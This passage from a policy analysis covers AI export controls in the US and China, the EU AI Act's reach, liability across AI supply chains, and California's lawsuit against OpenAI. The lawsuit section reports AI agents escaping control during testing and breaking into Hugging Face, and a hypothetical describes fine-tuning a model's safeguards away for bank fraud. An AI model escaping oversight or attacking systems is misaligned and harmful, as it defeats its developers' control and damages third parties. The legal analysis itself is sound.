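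Officials could instead treat each dangerous answer as the export. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Just Security's examples are a model that writes code for a missile guidance system or designs an advanced radar component. This theory matches the danger better, since an adversary benefits from the answer. Rozenshtein notes that it would justify a complete ban only if the developer's filters did not work. This theory also does not fit the June letter, which named the two models but no particular kind of answer.

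Congress could settle the matter by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The Act would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover remote use. The November rule on remote access does not raise this problem, because it attaches the licence to the chips in the data centre, which are physically exported.

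A court might have decided the question too. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used the models, sued on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The government could therefore send another developer a similar letter without a court having ruled on whether the first was lawful.

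Applying the order to employees could have done lasting damage. Rozenshtein points out that it barred some of the researchers who might have fixed the problem. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American developers are foreign-born, and concludes that such a ban excludes most of their engineers. That conclusion overstates the ban's reach, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Still, losing a tenth of a security team during an emergency would be a serious problem.

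### China's draft controls leave hosted access alone

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, companies could not export some of the 40 at all and would need permission to export the rest. The proposed ban includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure.

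China's draft export controls would cover a Chinese company that installed a restricted model in a data centre abroad, but not one that let foreigners use the model through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that is already public would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) adds that since the day the draft appeared, companies have had to register some transfers in advance.

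| Rule | Publishing weights | Sending weights privately to a foreign company | Letting foreigners use a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US category 4E091 (created 2025, never enforced, removed 2026) | No licence | Licence above 10^26 operations | No licence |
| US letter to Anthropic (June 2026) | Not at issue, because Anthropic keeps its weights private | Licence for two models | Licence for two models, if access is an export |
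| China's draft (October 2026) | Exempt if already public; otherwise simplified licensing | Ban or licence for listed technology | No licence |

China's approach is easier to apply, because a company knows when it installs a model abroad and doesn't have to ask each user's nationality. It also suits China's commercial interests, since Chinese developers can keep selling access. But access can also transfer knowledge, and the draft doesn't stop an American company from distilling a Chinese model through its API.

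The draft could also restrict the supply of open-weight models. If Moonshot needed permission to publish its next model, Beijing could delay or refuse the release. Foreign businesses would keep the versions they had already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind newer models. The likelihood of this depends on how demanding the "simplified" licensing is in practice.

### How far does EU law reach?

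The EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether it sells access through an API or offers the weights for download. The Act can also apply to a foreign company if people in the EU use its AI system's output. For example, if a firm in India used its own software to screen job applicants for a Spanish employer, the Act would cover the firm even though the software ran only in India.

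Most providers outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, which keeps the model's documentation, answers the AI Office's questions, and must resign if it believes the provider is breaking the law. Officials can contact the representative but can collect little from it, because the fine falls on the provider and the representative may be a small consultancy.

Some developers try to avoid EU rules by excluding the EU in their licences. The Commission accepts this in its guidelines if the exclusion is clear and covers products meant for the EU market. If another company still builds the model into such a product, that company becomes the model's provider. It would have to document a model it did not train, and might also have systemic-risk duties. Most companies would choose a different model, which is probably what the Commission wants.

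The licence for Meta's Llama 4 withholds rights to the family's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. But it lets Europeans use products that others have built with those models, so a company in Texas could build an app on Llama 4 and sell it in Paris. The Commission could therefore argue that Meta has not really excluded the EU market.

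### Who can be fined in practice?

| Who breaks the rules | Can the EU collect a fine? | What else can it do? |
|---|---|---|
| American developer with offices and customers in the EU | Yes | Order it to change or withdraw the model |
| Chinese developer that sells access in the EU but owns nothing there | With difficulty | Bar the service and press app stores to drop its app |
| Foreign developer that gives its weights away | Probably not | Press hosts to remove the files and act against businesses that break the law with them |
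| European company that builds a product on an excluded model | Yes | Order it to withdraw the product |
| Anonymous person who uploads an altered model | No, unless investigators identify the person | Ask the host to remove the file |

European regulators have already tried to enforce data protection law against a company outside the EU. The French, Italian and Greek regulators each fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €20 million in 2022. Clearview had no office in the EU and maintained that EU law did not apply to it. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These fines did not persuade Clearview to comply, but large fines might have more effect on a developer that hoped to sell to European businesses.

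In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights from Hugging Face, but running them at home did not send data to China, so the order dealt with much of the harm that concerned the authority.

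Both cases involved personal data, and the AI Office has yet to show how it would handle a foreign developer that refuses to pay. The Office's bargaining power depends on the size of the European market. A smaller country that threatened to exclude a model might lose it, as users everywhere lost Fable for 19 days because of a decision they had no part in. Governments outside the EU, the United States and China will often have to rely on their own hosts, businesses and criminal law.

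### Does restriction move the risk elsewhere?

A rule that works at home may push people towards models that nobody supervises. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (unrelated to the LessWrong essay of that name), argues that restricting access without a supervised alternative is likely to push people to informal channels, make countries more dependent on foreign cloud companies, and move demand to providers outside Western rules. Tech Policy Press' *AI export controls need a touchup not an overhaul* likewise warns that broad controls can leave officials knowing less about where models go.

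Events after the June order seem to support this. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. Sakana, a Japanese developer, promoted its model as free from the risk of export controls. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026.

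These facts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, and almost all of the rise on OpenRouter also came earlier, when low prices were a more obvious attraction. They show that customers had alternatives, but not that the order made them switch. The lasting effect may be on trust. A foreign hospital that has seen an American model become unavailable overnight has a good reason to keep an open-weight one as a backup.

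Gomes also cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Employers, not a government, had banned these tools, but the survey suggests that people keep using a convenient tool after someone bans it.

Whether harm increases when users move to an unmonitored model depends on how much misuse monitoring would have stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people try to misuse a hosted model and its monitoring stops 60, so 40 succeed. The government then cuts off access. If an equally capable model is available without monitoring, everyone who switches to it succeeds, and the restriction reduces harm only if more than 60 people give up. If the substitute works for only half of those who switch, the restriction reduces harm if more than 20 give up. So the case for restriction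 is strongest when a model can do something that no freely available model can.

Cutting off access also affects people who mean no harm. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. For a university elsewhere, a small open-weight model on its own computers may be the only AI it can run without sending data abroad.

Gomes favours combining wide access with supervision. Governments could subsidise monitored cloud services, chips could include checks on the kind of work they run, and an international body could work like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The cloud services are the most practical idea because honest users would have a reason to choose them. Built-in checks would come too late for the millions of chips already in use and would miss many small models, which, as Gomes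 notes, now run on consumer hardware.

The June order covered two models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's tests suggest that cutting off Fable did not keep the reported technique from foreign attackers, who could get the same help from a Chinese model. The case for restricting Mythos was stronger because it was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. But Anthropic had already limited Mythos to selected partners, and the order took it away from people who were using it to fix those flaws.

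## How do duties and liability fit together across the layers?

Each company in the AI supply chain usually knows only the companies it deals with directly. Suppose a clinic's chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose of a medicine. The developer of the underlying model knows how often the model gets numbers wrong, but not that a clinic is using it. The software company that built the chatbot knows which instructions and documents it added. The clinic knows that most of its patients are elderly and that no nurse reads the answers. These facts together would make the danger clear, but nobody knows all of them.

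In 2023 Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh called the limit of what a company can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". In a longer chain, more companies lie beyond that horizon. If six companies form a chain and each knows only its neighbours, a company at either end knows just one of the other five. The patient may know only the clinic, and so not know whom else to sue.

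Technical standards for AI agents do not fill this gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that such standards can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The agent registry it proposes would help a court find a defendant, but the clinic would still not know about the model's trouble with numbers.

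### What EU law makes companies pass on

The EU AI Act requires some information to move along the chain, mostly one link at a time.

| From | To | Information | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Integrator | What the model can and cannot do, how to connect it, and the type and origin of its training data | Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk |
| Supplier of another component | Integrator of a high-risk system | Information and technical access, set out in a written agreement | Starts in December 2027 or later; free and open-source tools are exempt |
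| Integrator | Deployer | Instructions covering accuracy, known risks and human oversight | High-risk systems only; starts in December 2027 or later |
| Deployer | Integrator and authorities | Warnings of danger and reports of serious incidents | High-risk systems only; starts in December 2027 or later |
| Deployer | Model developer | Nothing directly | The developer depends on the integrator to pass on complaints |

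*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes how these documents build on one another. The integrator uses the developer's description of the model to assess the risks of its own product, and then writes instructions for the deployer. Anything the developer leaves out can therefore be missing from the deployer's instructions too. The Act does not list error rates for particular tasks among the things developers must tell integrators, and it lets developers protect trade secrets, so the clinic might never learn that the model has trouble with doses.

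Teichmann also points out that logs can help the deployer supervise a system and help its suppliers see what went wrong. The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs, but it doesn't require them to send the logs to the developer. A clinic would also need a lawful basis for sharing its patients' conversations.

### What contracts add

An integrator can use a contract to get what the law does not guarantee. It might ask for test results, a right to inspect the developer's records, or a promise that the developer will pay if the model causes harm. It might also ask for advance notice of changes, which is especially valuable with a hosted model because the developer can replace the model after the integrator has tested its chatbot, and the chatbot may then behave differently.

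A hospital group with millions of patients can negotiate such terms, while a software company with four employees usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, which often cap the developer's liability at about a year's fees. If the software company pays €6,000 a year for access to the model and its chatbot causes €1 million in damage, under such a cap it could recover at most about 0.6% of that amount from the developer, even if the model was the main cause.

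Customers at the end of the chain can face similar terms. JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A customer may be able to limit an agent's spending, but cannot inspect or retrain it. EU law protects consumers against unfair contract terms, but small businesses generally get much less protection.

Lawmakers could leave most of these bargains alone but forbid terms that limit a supplier's liability for a danger it knew about and failed to disclose. A developer that had measured the model's errors with doses would then have a financial reason to tell the software company. The rule might tempt some developers not to test, so lawmakers would have to pair it with a duty to test.

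### Fault, strict liability and shared responsibility

Liability law has to settle whether a company must pay, using a rule such as fault or strict product liability. If others are responsible too, it also needs a rule for how much the company owes, such as joint liability or proportional shares.

Under a fault rule, the patient must show that a company failed to take reasonable care. Courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Suppose a check on doses would cost the software company €20,000 a year and reduce the yearly chance of a €1 million injury from 4% to 1%. The check would prevent €30,000 of expected harm a year, so leaving it out looks careless. If it cost €50,000 a year, leaving it out might be reasonable, in which case the patient would get no compensation.

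Companies can be liable for harm caused by AI even when its behavior is unpredictable. Blycha and colleagues explain that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. A company that knows its chatbot can give wrong doses need not have foreseen the particular answer that caused harm. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That year, a US court allowed a job applicant to proceed with a claim that Workday, whose software screens applicants, had acted as the agent of the employers using it. Both suppliers and deployers can therefore face claims under laws written long before these products existed.

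Under strict product liability, the patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The maker pays even if the €50,000 check was not worth its cost. This helps when knowledge is split among companies, because a patient can more easily show that a chatbot gave a deadly answer than find out who neglected which test. But Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for agents could discourage companies from using them if there is no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

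### When one of the companies is insolvent

Suppose the patient's damage is €1 million. A court finds the developer 20% responsible, the integrator 50% and the deployer 30%, but the integrator is insolvent and has no insurance.

Under proportional shares, each company owes only its own part. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can then try to recover from the others. The result also depends on who absorbs the insolvent company's €500,000.

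| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Patient goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | €200,000 | €300,000 | €500,000 |
| Joint liability; the solvent companies divide the missing share 20:30 | €400,000 | €600,000 | €0 |
| Joint liability; the developer pays first and recovers only the deployer's own share | €700,000 | €300,000 | €0 |
| Joint liability; the deployer pays first and recovers only the developer's own share | €200,000 | €800,000 | €0 |

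Joint liability protects the patient, but it can make a developer with a fifth of the responsibility pay 70% of the damage. The developer might then refuse customers who have little money, which would hurt small integrators. Proportional liability avoids that, but it rewards a large company for having a small, poorly funded firm build the risky part of the product. If that firm fails, the patient bears the loss.

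California uses a mixture in fault-based injury cases. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each pays only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. If $600,000 of a $1 million loss were economic, the patient in this example would recover $800,000.

Compulsory insurance would deal with the problem more directly. If the integrator had been insured for €500,000, the patient would receive full compensation under either rule, and neither of the other companies would pay more than its share. Insurers would first need enough information about AI accidents to set premiums.

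Courts also need a basis for choosing the percentages. Teichmann proposes allocating regulatory duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, and a judge could use the same criteria to divide liability. The integrator had the most control over the chatbot's answers, for example, while the developer could best foresee errors with numbers. Even so, one reasonable judge might assign the developer 10% and another 30%.

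### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there will generally have to rely on its existing law until it acts.

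The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product. According to its recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, this applies whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The software company in the example is therefore strictly liable if its chatbot is defective. The clinic is also strictly liable if it put its own name on the chatbot and presented itself as the manufacturer. Otherwise, the patient would need a different legal ground to sue the clinic, such as fault.

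The developer can be liable too, as the manufacturer of a defective component. A hosted model seems to count as a component, because the definition includes digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. If the model was defective, the developer and the software company are jointly liable, and the patient can claim the whole €1 million from the developer when the software company is insolvent. The developer is not liable under the directive if the defect comes from the chatbot's design, or if the only mistake was in a document that the software company added.

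Several provisions help claimants with split knowledge. Once a patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can also obtain a presumption of a defect or causal link by showing that it is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

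A breach of the AI Act's safety requirements could help an injured person win compensation. But the high-risk duties have been postponed, and until they start, there are fewer mandatory rules that a defective system could breach. A high-risk system's logs may also be gone before an injured person sues, because deployers may generally delete them after six months, while the person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

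Manufacturers can still avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to argue for a chatbot that invents facts, since this weakness is well known. They can also argue that the defect arose after the sale, but not if it came from software or a missing safety update that was still within their control. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

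Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. This test has no compute threshold, so a company that removed a model's safeguards with 0.1% of the original training compute could be strictly liable for injuries if it sold the result, even though it would be far below the AI Act's one-third threshold.

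Someone who modifies a product can escape liability if the defect lies in a part they did not change. This rule is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but fine-tuning can alter weights throughout a model, so a court may struggle to identify a part that the modifier did not change.

### Losses the directive does not cover

People can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work, but companies cannot claim for their losses. According to the recitals, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability either. A job applicant whom a biased hiring tool rejects, or a furniture maker whose purchasing agent pays a fraudster, has to rely on other law.

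The directive also leaves a gap for harm during development, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were unreleased, and the victim was a company, so the directive would not have covered the harm.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have renewed the debate over liability, including for harm during testing. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, and the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

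Kokalari's answer conflates two purposes of the law, penalizing violations and compensating victims. Stanciuc reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their agents, but any fine would go to the public budget, not to a company that has to rebuild its servers after a break-in.

### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue in its defence that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The rule has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

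The law does not create a new kind of claim or divide responsibility between companies. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to someone else's share of the fault. The California Legislature amended *AB 316* in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained. In the dosing case, the software company could not simply blame the model, but it could argue that the clinic should have had a nurse check the answers.

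Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition may help most in long supply chains, where everyone might otherwise blame a machine that cannot pay. It helps less when a claimant cannot find out which company was careless, because the law contains nothing like the EU's presumptions of defect.

### California's case against OpenAI

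On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

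*People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* rests on two older areas of law. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares) and that misleading statements about its safety broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. The nuisance claim does not require proof that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, so it avoids the difficulty prosecutors would face under the hacking statute.

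Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. The state also seeks $2,500 per violation, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. Eighty would cost $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, while a million would cost $2.5 billion.

OpenAI told reporters that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other developers share the problem, that is a good reason for a general statute, but it does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

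Foreseeability will probably be central. AB 316 may prevent OpenAI from blaming its agents' autonomy, but the company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. A 2017 California appeals court decision offers some precedent for using nuisance law against a dangerous business practice. It upheld the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing of its dangers. Those companies had sold their product to the public, whereas OpenAI's models were still in testing.

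The case is less than three weeks old, and the court does not appear to have ruled on any of the claims. Even before a verdict, the case could bring out facts that reporting rules have not. Bonta says OpenAI answered earlier subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents, and a judge can order fuller disclosure. If California wins, the judge may have to write detailed safety rules for one developer, which an expert regulator would be better equipped to do.

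### One fraud traced through every layer

A hypothetical case shows how these rules work together across countries. A Chinese lab trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes its weights under a free licence. An American site hosts the files. A pseudonymous hobbyist in California fine-tunes the model to impersonate bank staff and stop refusing requests, then uploads the new version.

A Serbian firm runs that version on 16 H100 chips rented from a data centre in Finland and sells access online to customers in the EU. One customer, who signed up under a false name, uses it to pose as a bank and persuades a pensioner in Lyon to transfer €60,000.

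| Step | Main duty | Who can be reached | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab publishes the weights | Under the AI Act, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | The lab, if it has assets or customers in the EU | It need not tell later users about risks, and it cannot recall the files |
| The site hosts both versions | Under EU law, act on reports of illegal content | The site | The files may not be illegal, and copies survive removal |
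| The hobbyist removes the safeguards | Take reasonable care not to harm others | The hobbyist, if the site's records reveal who it is | The change used 0.01% of the original compute, so the AI Act's model duties do not apply |
| The Serbian firm sells access | Under the AI Act, disclose that customers are dealing with AI and mark its output | The firm, with difficulty, and the payment company it uses | It has no assets in the EU and need not verify its customers |
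| The data centre rents out the chips | No general duty to check customers | The data centre | The US remote-access rule does not cover a Serbian firm, and 16 chips are about 2% of its threshold |
| The customer deceives the pensioner | Criminal law against fraud | The customer, if bank records lead to the right person | The money may be gone |

The people who did most to cause the loss are hard to find or have little money. The hosting site and the data centre are easy to find and may be able to pay, but they probably broke no rule. Joint liability does not help here, because it makes one liable party cover another's share but does not make a company liable if that company had no duty.

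The pensioner could sue the hobbyist in California. Under AB 316, the hobbyist could not use the defense that the model acted autonomously, but could still argue that the fraudster's deliberate act caused the loss. The Product Liability Directive does not apply, because the pensioner lost only money.

If the Serbian firm had instead sold the model as a health adviser and its advice had injured a customer in Lyon, the directive would probably make the firm liable as a manufacturer. The hobbyist would be exempt because the software was free and supplied outside any business, but according to the recitals, the firm is liable for free components it builds into its product. The lab's position is less certain, because giving weights away to attract paying customers might count as commercial activity.

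The customer would still have to collect from a company in Serbia. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also makes the importer or authorised representative liable or, if there is neither, a company that stores and ships the goods. Software sold directly over the internet may involve none of these parties. An online marketplace can be liable if it presented the product as its own and fails to name a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked.

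One way to protect the pensioner is to give the companies that can be reached a limited duty once they know about the danger. If a victim or the police showed the data centre that a customer was running a service built for bank fraud, the data centre would have to investigate and, if the report was right, stop serving that customer. If it ignored the report, it would share liability for later losses. It would not have to monitor all its customers. The hosting site could have a similar duty for models that uploaders advertise for fraud. Neither duty would help the first victim, and the Serbian firm could move to another data centre.

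The pensioner's bank could act sooner, since it handles the transfer. Banks in the euro area already have to check whether the name a customer enters matches the recipient's account, although a fraudster can talk a frightened customer into ignoring a warning. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who were tricked into making a payment within the country, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks normally each pay half. The victim does not have to prove which bank was careless or whether a model wrote the script. A similar rule in France could repay the pensioner in full, but if it also excluded foreign payments, the fraudster could get around it by using an account abroad.
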